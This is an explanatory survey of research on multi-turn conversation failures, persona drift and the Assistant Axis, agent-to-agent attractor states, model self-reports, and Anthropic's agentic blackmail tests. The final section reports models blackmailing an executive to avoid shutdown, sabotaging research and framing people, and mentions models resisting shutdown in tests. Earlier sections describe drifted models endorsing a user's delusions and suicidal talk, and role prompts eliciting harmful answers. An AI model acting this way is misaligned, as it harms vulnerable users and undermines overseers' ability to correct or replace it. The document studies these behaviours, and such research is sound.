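|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Listing the pieces at the end recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost. Repeating them at every turn recovered less than a fifth, but it is the more realistic remedy because users in real conversations don't always know which message will be their last.

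A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to a new chat. The user should read this summary first, because any assumptions the model has mixed into it will become part of the new request. Notes that a service saves for later conversations could carry over assumptions in the same way.

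The researchers think they underestimated the problem because their simulated users always supplied everything the model needed, which made them more cooperative than real users. But the simulated users' job was to reveal facts, not to object to mistakes. A real user would probably have asked where the four made-up pastries came from.

### When the user questions an answer

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) examines how models respond to such objections. The researchers gave five models 2,511 mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that have none, because a fact is missing or the problem makes no sense. One of the unanswerable problems is how many crayons somebody has if each of 16 rows contains −6 crayons. After the model replied, the researchers asked "Are you sure?", asked whether it was sure of the specific answer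 it had given, or suggested another answer, which was always 36.

The models solved between 85 and 98 percent of the ordinary problems. They avoided giving a number on only 18 to 45 percent of the impossible ones. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated that there were −96 crayons. The researchers had told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to give an answer.

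An automatic classifier found that about 70 percent of Claude's wrong answers to impossible problems, and 60 percent of GPT-4o's, mentioned that something was amiss. The classifier was right only about 75 percent of the time, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that the models often had the information they needed to ask a question but answered anyway.

The challenges affected the models very differently. Three of the models responded as follows on the ordinary problems, with each range covering the three kinds of challenge.

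| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

A user gains little from questioning GPT-4o, because it usually repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong. The DeepSeek model often changed its answer when questioned, but it was about equally likely to end up right whether its first answer was right or wrong. Claude looks best in the table, though its correction rate is based on only about 50 wrong answers.

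On the impossible problems, Claude withdrew its wrong number in 34 to 46 percent of cases when the user asked whether it was sure, but in only 13 percent when the user suggested 36. After that suggestion, it gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times, roughly 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. GPT-4o showed no such tendency.

When people accept a correction, they normally have some reason to think it is right. Claude's replies of "36" looked like acceptance, but the number was unrelated to the problem. GPT-4o resisted the false suggestion, but it also resisted most of the justified doubts. Lachenmaier and colleagues used mathematics because the answers are easy to check. They expect similar patterns in other subjects but have not yet tested any.

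### Solving puzzles with a person

Testing whether a person and a model get better at understanding each other requires a real person, not a program that types questions. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley had 40 people solve picture puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typing messages. In each pair, the helper could see a pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to recreate it from 24 similar-looking pieces. Half of the people played the helper and half played the worker. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in new arrangements. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of what the worker had built so far.

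In older experiments on this kind of task, pairs of people gradually settled on short names for the pieces and made fewer mistakes. But the pairs with GPT-4.1 did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next. Like human pairs, they solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress, because the helper could then see a misplaced piece without anyone having to ask.

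When human pairs lose this view, they usually talk more to make up for it. The people working with GPT-4.1 did not, and both sides made fewer clarifications and repairs than the pairs with a shared view. One reason may be that people stop asking questions when the answers don't help. In one exchange from the logs, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece, without asking the person to describe the arrangement.

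The names for the pieces also developed differently than they do between people. People shortened theirs to phrases like "the checkerboard", while the model kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Convergence came mainly from people adapting to the model. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it mentioned the identification numbers its software used for the pieces, and some people started using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Poelitz and colleagues mention two other studies from 2026 in which people and models did converge on names for objects.

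In one exchange, a person asked GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines. Once the piece was down, the person told the model to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person asked for the same piece, but the model placed it in the original orientation, and the person had to repeat the correction. The researchers describe this as forgetting a repair. The model's choice can be defended, since the new pattern might have needed the original orientation, but a human worker who remembered the first correction would probably have asked which way to place the piece.

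Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and the researchers compared their results with those of human pairs from earlier experiments, some of whom spoke instead of typing. Another model, or the same one with different instructions, might have behaved differently.

### Missing common ground or poor use of the text

A model could fail all these tests because it does not keep track of what both speakers have accepted, or simply because it makes poor use of information spread over a long text. The summarising task in Laban and Hayashi's experiment gives some support to the second explanation. The user supplied new documents at each turn, and by the eighth turn 20 percent of the models' citations were to the latest documents, compared with 8 percent to those from the second or third turn.

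But most of their conversations were short, and in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the loss appeared with as few as two turns. In the table above, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when a single message listed all the pieces and 76.6 when the same list came at the end of a conversation. In both cases the latest message contained everything the model needed, so it did not have to search for anything. The difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own attempts at an answer.

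This looks more like a failure to keep track of what has been accepted. In the snowball example, the model guessed that Jay needed 30 snowballs, which the user never said. Between people, such a guess would stay provisional until the other person had heard it and not objected. A transcript shows who wrote each message, but not which statements have been accepted. A network could still learn to treat its own guesses differently from the user's facts, but the 14-point loss suggests that GPT-4o did so only in part. Researchers could test this more directly by replacing the model's wrong attempts with a neutral reply, such as a request for the remaining details, and leaving the user's messages unchanged.

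Performance doesn't fall in every long conversation. When Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, neither model did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences could be translated without changing the earlier ones, so the models had no earlier guesses to undo. Someone who asks a chatbot a series of separate questions may therefore never run into the problem.

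Most of these experiments also measured what models do without being told to check their understanding. A well-timed instruction can change this behavior, as the RIFTS result shows, but a general one may only produce more questions, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5. The newest model tested in any of the five studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the people in the puzzle experiment worked only with GPT-4.1. Developers may have trained later models to ask at better moments.

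## How stable a language model's character is, 2024–2026

A developer can give a chatbot a character by describing it in the system message. As the conversation grows, this description makes up less and less of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long such descriptions keep working.

### Two copies of Llama in conversation

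Researchers connected two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, and gave each copy its own instruction. For example, one might have to reply in French while the other had to be joyful. The copies talked for eight rounds. To test the French speaker at round five, the researchers went back to that round in the transcript, replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question about visiting London, and had the model answer it. A short program gave a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer was to be in French. The researchers wrote 100 instructions, each with a test of this kind. Some instructions concerned the format of answers, and others gave the model facts to remember.

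The average score across 200 conversations fell steadily. The model also began to follow an instruction that only the other copy had received. To check this, the researchers asked the model to describe a disappointing experience, for instance, and measured how joyful the answer was. BlenderBot's guest had similarly picked up his partner's identity when he announced that he was a thief.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model paid less attention to its instruction as the conversation went on. For each new token, a transformer divides its attention among the tokens so far, so the researchers added up the share that went to the system message. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, this share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before its next one. If attention were spread evenly, the share would shrink a little with every token, and a 100-token instruction would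 go from 10 percent in a 1,000-token conversation to 5 percent in a 2,000-token one.

That measurement came from one of the model's many attention heads, and it shows only that the model's attention to the system message and its adherence to it fell together. The researchers then boosted the attention given to the system message, which kept the model closer to its instruction with less loss of performance than two other remedies caused. This supports their explanation, but extra attention to an instruction might help even if a loss of attention hadn't caused the drift.

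The problem persists in models newer than LLaMA2. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues, which found that several kinds of model follow instructions less well as conversations get longer.

### Finding the Assistant among 275 characters

Most people who open a chatbot talk to its default character, the Assistant, which comes from post-training. To find out whether this character drifts too, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked for it in the internal numbers of three models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

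The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle, a ghost and a consultant. They wrote five versions of an instruction to play each role. Under each version, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. For each role, they averaged the network's internal numbers at a middle layer over every token of the remaining answers to get a vector. They obtained a vector for the Assistant in the same way, using instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no instruction.

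The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average for the Assistant) − (average for the other roles)

When v is scaled to length 1, a reply's position on the axis is h · v, where h is the reply's vector. Suppose a network had only two internal numbers, and the averages were (5, 4) for the Assistant and (1, 1) for the other roles. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

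| | Internal numbers | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, average | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Other roles, average | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| A new reply | (2, 3) | 3.4 |

The new reply lies between the two averages, somewhat closer to the other roles.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the Assistant Axis reflects a real pattern in the model, since a line can be drawn between any two averages. They first analysed the role vectors without the Assistant and found the direction along which the roles differed most. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other. The order of the roles was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the researchers added the Assistant, it was 3 percent of the full range from the consultants' end. This direction was also similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle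 layer.

The researchers also pushed models away from the Assistant by changing their internal numbers during writing. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a stronger push, it became a coder called C-17 who prayed to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became mystical or theatrical when pushed far enough.

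The axis describes only part of what happens in the network. In ordinary chats, all the directions that distinguished the roles together accounted for 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the network's internal numbers. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

### Which conversations move the model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each of four kinds: help with coding, help with writing, talk resembling therapy, and philosophical talk about AI. The tested models received no system message. They drifted only slightly from the Assistant end during the coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This pattern held for all three models with each of the three simulated users.

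The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position, although "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. The content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. The messages that moved it away included emotional disclosures, demands to say what its existence felt like, and complaints that it was hiding behind its training. In a long conversation of that sort, each message tends to resemble the last, so the messages themselves keep the model away from the Assistant.

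A model that has moved away from its Assistant character can also move back. In one conversation, the opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and Qwen started far from the Assistant. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen gradually returned to its normal position. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts, though it had consistently answered earlier requests of this kind.

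Li and colleagues' explanation, that attention to the system message fades, can't account for these movements, because these models had no system message. The two experiments probably measured different weaknesses. An assigned instruction exists only in the text of the conversation. Training builds the Assistant into the network, but a suitable message can still bring out another character.

Moving away from the Assistant made harmful replies more likely, but not inevitable. The researchers opened 2,750 conversations with Qwen in different roles and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions in turn. Across the models they tested, the first reply's position relative to the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave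 more harmful answers. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies close to the Assistant.

Some of the worst replies came in conversations where nobody was trying to provoke them. A simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, a user in distress grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. Both models had moved far from the Assistant by then. Kevin Roose's questions about Bing Chat's "shadow self" resemble the messages that caused such movement, but outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened in Bing's model, because it was never public.

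Programs played the users in these experiments, though people read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The three models were much less capable than the best available, and none of them reasoned before answering.

### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the movement with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis, τ, and corrects the internal numbers whenever they fall below it:

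h_new = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the two-number example, suppose the minimum, τ, is 6, a little below the Assistant's average of 6.4. The new reply is at 3.4, which is 2.6 too low, so the method adds 2.6 × (0.8, 0.6) and changes (2, 3) to (4.08, 4.56), which is at exactly 6. A reply that is already above 6 stays as it is. The real minimum was close to the average position of the Assistant's own replies, and the researchers had to apply the method at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

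The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the number of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, so a rate of 80 percent would fall to about 32. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence hardly changed. However, the researchers used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so new prompts might show a smaller benefit or some loss of ability.

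The researchers also replayed the conversations with the distressed and deluded users, keeping the users' messages the same. The capped models still offered support, but they suggested contact with other people and stopped endorsing the delusions. These were only a handful of examples, and the replays could not show how a real user would have responded to the new replies.

Capping makes a chatbot's manner steadier but doesn't give it a record of what it has said. A capped model could stay calm and helpful while giving two different ages for itself.

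### Models left to talk to each other

A conversation between models can settle into a pattern without a human user to introduce new subjects and objections. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90 percent of their conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in an exchange of symbols. The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points.

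Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractor states in models from several companies. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were two different models. They used software to turn each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected the model's way of talking more than the topic.

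Debates between copies of the same model started out similar across models, then diverged as each model moved in its own direction. A small language model rated the messages for various traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33, while the next model scored 0.12. Grok 4.1 agreed least with its partner and rebutted it most. Nvidia's Nemotron was the most intense and agreed a great deal, so its debates tended to end in emphatic consensus.

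Ko and Geiping also calculated a score for how separate each model's endings were from those of its nearest neighbour:

score(A) = (average squared distance from A's endings to B's) / (spread of A's endings)

The spread is the average squared distance of A's endings from their own centre. The average squared distance between A's endings and B's equals the spread of A plus the spread of B plus the squared distance between their centres. The score divides this total by the spread of A, so it can't be below 1. All the scores were above 1, and the researchers took this to mean that the regions were separate. But two models whose endings were scattered over the same region would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are lower than that, and the highest is 4.08.

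The better evidence is that the models returned to similar regions when Ko and Geiping reran some of the debates. The models also diverged from one another when the researchers assigned no sides and just asked for a discussion, so the debate format did not cause the divergence.

When two different models debated, each usually finished closer to its partner's typical ending than it otherwise would. If model A normally finishes at 0 on a line and model B at 10, then A finishing at 3 with B means it has moved 30 percent of the way. By this measure, Claude Haiku moved 27 percent on average, the least of any model, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 67 percent. Claude Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation. The models also moved away from the line between their typical endings, by about 80 percent of its length, so their new endings were not simple blends of the two styles.

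After every turn, the researchers gave each model a questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT instances assigned to oppose ended up in support. Grok stayed strongly supportive even when its messages had come to resemble its partner's, so a model's manner and its stated position can change separately.

### A character with gaps

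One explanation for this instability is that nobody ever fully specified the Assistant. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that pretraining rewards a base model for picking up clues about a writer's mood, knowledge and opinions, because these help it predict what the writer will say next. A real writer has all of these, even if the text reveals only a few. In the first assistant dialogues, there was no such person behind the Assistant's lines, because theaut­hors were inventing them for a kind of machine that did not yet exist.

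*Signifier flotation devices* (2025), an essay that follows this argument, traces the character to Anthropic's 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The Assistant was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but many different characters fit that description. According to nostalgebraist, a model has to fill in the rest from its training, including what people have written about earlier chatbots.

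A commenter on *the void* made the same point with an invented alien called a xyzzy. Someone writing the xyzzy's half of a dialogue may know its planet, climate and usual sayings, but not what it would say about video games. The writer therefore invents an answer and builds on it. Another writer, or the same one on another day, would invent a different answer.

Several respondents accepted that the Assistant began this way but doubted that it was still true. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. A commenter on *the void* thought Claude was probably an exception because of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rates replies against a written description of the character. In reply, nostalgebraist called this the right basic approach and wanted it to become the main stage of post-training. Users should then find the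 character's refusals as predictable as a friend's.

Another objection concerned reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some outputs over others. The commenter who raised it imagined a model that has learned to end every story with a wedding party. Such a model can assume the wedding is coming and prepare for it, so it doesn't need to keep working out what kind of author it is imitating. If the Assistant works this way, training has given it firm habits, and its character is more settled than *the void* suggests. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will stay this much like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning.

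Others replied that people are much the same. Richard Ngo wrote that being "Richard" did not tell him what to think of the essay. He had to consult a few things he believed about himself, such as that he was polite, and construct an opinion to fit. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, added that one person can speak as several characters, as improvising actors do. The comparison is imperfect because hunger, tiredness and unresolved quarrels limit which characters a person can keep up, even when he is unsure of his opinions. A language model has no such needs, though training may have given it something that limits it in the same way.

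One way to test the argument is to train a model to imitate a real, well-documented person, such as Abraham Lincoln, whom one commenter suggested. If gaps in the character cause inconsistency, that model should be more consistent than the usual Assistant. The closest thing to such a test so far is a bot that nostalgebraist trained on his own blog. He doesn't consider it a clean test, partly because the early versions used GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

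Lu and colleagues have some evidence on what filled the gaps in the Assistant's character. They took the Assistant Axis from finished chat models and applied it to the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had not had post-training. When they pushed the base models towards the Assistant, completions of phrases such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and far fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to have inherited much of its manner from helpful professionals in the pretraining text. This fits *the void*, since a model given a vaguely defined character could be expected to borrow from similar ones, but it also suggests that the borrowing was fairly orderly.

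### Whether a model can report on itself

Having a consistent character is different from having an accurate picture of it. *On the functional self of LLMs* distinguishes a model's "functional self", a deeply ingrained character with lasting values and preferences, from its self-model, and proposes studying how each affects the other. A chatbot could be polite in every conversation, describe itself wrongly, and forget a promise it made ten minutes ago. Manner, self-description and memory of promises therefore need separate tests, and the measurements of drift described so far mostly concern manner.

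A language model's self-reports are hard to test because its training data contains so much text about AI. A chatbot's statement that it is helpful and sometimes makes mistakes may repeat a description that would fit any chatbot. Lu and colleagues review several experiments designed to avoid this problem.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, then asked them about the behaviour without showing any examples of it. The models could describe what they had learned to do. Wang and colleagues later produced the same effect by adding a single direction to a model's internal numbers. This allows a fairly simple explanation. A direction that makes a model take risks, for example, might also make the word "risky" more likely when the model describes itself. The description would then be accurate and have the same cause as the behaviour, even if the model had not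 examined itself.

Binder and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations. High accuracy alone would prove little, because most chatbots respond alike and any of them could guess another's answers. They therefore compared each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, and the models predicted their own responses more accurately. Suppose model A predicts its own answers correctly 60 percent of the time, and model B, after studying many of A's past answers, predicts them correctly 45 percent of the time. The 15-point gap would suggest that A has information about itself that its past answers don't reveal, provided that B is at least as good at prediction in general.

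Models can also recognise their own writing to some extent. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from text by people and other models. This ability might help a chatbot notice lines that a developer had inserted under its name. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found a direction in a small Llama model that was active when it correctly recognised its own text. They could make the model claim or deny having written something by adjusting this direction. Its claims therefore depend on a specific part of the network, and an error in that part can make them wrong.

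In a 2025 study of introspective awareness at Anthropic, Lindsey added a pattern representing some concept to a model's internal numbers and asked about it. Models could sometimes put the added concept into words. Merely mentioning it would be weak evidence, because adding a pattern for the sea makes talk of the sea more likely whether or not the model has noticed anything. It is more telling if the model first reports that something is unusual. Even then, researchers need control trials with nothing added, since a model might often claim to notice something when asked. The evidence can be written as a ratio, like that for threats:

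P(report | pattern added) / P(report | nothing added)

If a model reported a pattern in 30 percent of the trials that had one and 2 percent of the trials that didn't, the ratio of the two rates would be 15. Its reports would be informative even though it missed most of the patterns. If the rates were 30 and 28 percent, its reports would be nearly worthless.

These experiments suggest that models have some information about themselves beyond what they have read, though mostly in narrow tasks that the researchers set up. The experiments don't show that a model uses this information to keep its behaviour consistent. A commenter on *the void* described three possibilities. A model's picture of itself might shape its behaviour during a conversation, as a person's does. It might have mattered only during training. Or it might have no effect, so changing a model's descriptions of itself would not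 change its behaviour. The commenter also noted that an assistant will answer no if asked whether it would resist being shut down, while some models have resisted in tests.

### Keeping a commitment

A self-model, as defined earlier, also has to preserve commitments, such as when a chatbot agrees to a user's request for short answers. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues, who found that models gradually stop following such restrictions and return to their usual way of responding. The commitment is lost even though the character is stable. A model with a very strong default manner might be worse at keeping a commitment, because the commitment has to override a stronger habit.

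In the guessing games run by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o's replies were consistent but its secret choice changed, which is the opposite combination. Writing the choice into the context fixed this, but LLaMA2 gradually stopped following the instruction to reply in French even though that was written down too.

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a simulated user confided in Qwen and became increasingly isolated. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". Unless the service saves a note of that promise, the model may start the same person's next chat with no record of them.

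## Stories about AI in the training text and blackmail in tests, 2025–2026

Bing Chat threatened to report a student to the authorities, but it could only search the web and print text. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing tests in which a language model controlled an email account and came across information it could use against somebody.

### A fictional company's inbox

An early version of the blackmail test appeared in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company placed the model in a fictional company, where emails revealed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term effects of its actions on its goals. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent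 of runs even when the emails stated that the replacement shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement did not share them.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on sixteen models from several companies. The models acted as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks by using software tools. In the test, the model monitors the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the following blackmail rates.

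| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The Decoder reports that the 96 percent for Claude comes from a text-only version of the test. VentureBeat reports rates between 65 and 96 percent for leading models in tests that included a conflict over goals.

The blackmail rates depend heavily on the scenario. Lynch and colleagues gave the models a goal, a threat to that goal and a damaging secret about the person behind the threat. A rate of 96 percent under these conditions does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Anthropic has said that it has not seen this behaviour in actual use.

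The models usually wrote out some reasoning before acting. In one typical passage, the model wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, that a shutdown would prevent this, and that the affair was the most effective leverage against Kyle. It also called the plan "an ethical gray area". The model's text presented the threat as a way to prevent the shutdown, unlike a threat copied by Cleverbot. The written reasons may still differ from the calculations that produced the email.

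In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute warn against reading too much into results like these. They compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The complaint about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail study, which counted outcomes over many runs, but a high count does not explain why the models behaved this way.

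### Falling back on pretraining

A year later, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which considered three possible causes of the behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

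They think the blackmail was largely due to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats with a user in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it had tools and worked on its own. They think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it with what an AI in such a story would be likely to do, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction. This explanation applies the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues to a model that can act.

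In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave it a random name instead of Claude. This suggests that its safety training was tied to the character called Claude and had less effect on other characters. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

Another test also showed a difference between the character and the model. After training on documents about Claude's values, models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference.

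The role in the prompt also affects models from other companies. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of the blackmail test in which assigning GPT-4.1 the role of "principal" cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 11 percent in the scenario about an affair. In a scenario about bribery, the combined role of principal and mother cut the rate from 36 to 8 percent. These results fit the idea that the model plays a character, though naming a responsible role may also work as an indirect instruction to behave responsibly. Neither experiment shows where the default behaviour came from.

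To rule out the other two causes, Kutasov and colleagues continued training several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. Misconduct fell during this training, even in the version that had received no special preparation, and they took this as evidence that post-training had not created the problem. However, they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness. The result is good evidence that those tasks did not cause the problem, but it provides little evidence about tasks that reward a model for solving difficult problems by any means that works.

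### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and used about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to act unethically. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

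They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned from ordinary prompts followed by responses that discussed the ethics of the situation at more length. The misconduct rate fell to about 3 percent. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the improvement must have come from something else in the responses, most plausibly their reasoning.

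Three million tokens of ordinary advice conversations gave the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the artificial scenarios, which had brought the rate down to around 1 percent. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude has no action to take. For example, someone responsible for a power grid's computer security asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to set a specific limit, because the people who know the grid should make that decision.

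The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned about AI in pretraining. They trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Many of the stories described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. After the usual chat training, the blackmail rate was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without the documents and stories. These figures cover blackmail alone, so they can't be compared directly with the fall from 22 to 3 percent, which averages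 three tests.

### From the remedy back to the cause

Anthropic described these results more boldly to the public, saying in a statement quoted by The Next Web that it believed the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) presented this as blaming a genre of fiction.

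Better stories can reduce blackmail without worse stories having caused it. One way to see this is to convert each rate p into log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The new documents lowered the rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, a drop of 2.07 in log odds, from 0.62 to −1.45. Stories about evil AI could have contributed the whole original 0.62, if all other influences cancelled out. They could also have contributed nothing, if the 0.62 came from novels about human blackmailers. Subtracting 2.07 gives −1.45 in both cases, so the experiment would have produced the same two rates.

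*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay from May 2026, makes this objection. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The critic accepts that pretraining affects behaviour, but thinks Anthropic made a much narrower claim without demonstrating it. In the discussion below the essay, the critic offers two other explanations that fit the same data. The model might have combined stories of humans blackmailing one another with the scenario's heavy plot cues, and played the part of a disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak tendency to seek power, and blackmail looked like a way to get it. Training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed either tendency.

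Another participant in the discussion compared the scenario's plot cues to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown early in a play must go off before the end. An email about an affair has no bearing on the company's business, so a reader who found it in a story would expect somebody to use it. A model trained to predict text could learn this pattern from almost any fiction, including fiction with no AI in it.

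That participant also defended Anthropic's evidence as useful, though not conclusive. If new documents in the style of pretraining text change behaviour after later training, then expectations from pretraining can survive that training, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. The success of the advice conversations does not count against the explanation, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. On this reading, the evidence supports an influence from pretraining fairly well but does not settle what evil-AI stories in particular contributed.

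The critic worried that Anthropic's account would shift blame to novelists and to people who warn about AI. The critic argued that if their writing did make a model dangerous, the company that chose to train on it would still be responsible. The operator's choice of training text mattered in the same way for Cleverbot and Tay.

### Changing the AI text in pretraining

A more direct test is to pretrain similar models on different amounts of text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the text, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more received the ordinary text plus artificial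 documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

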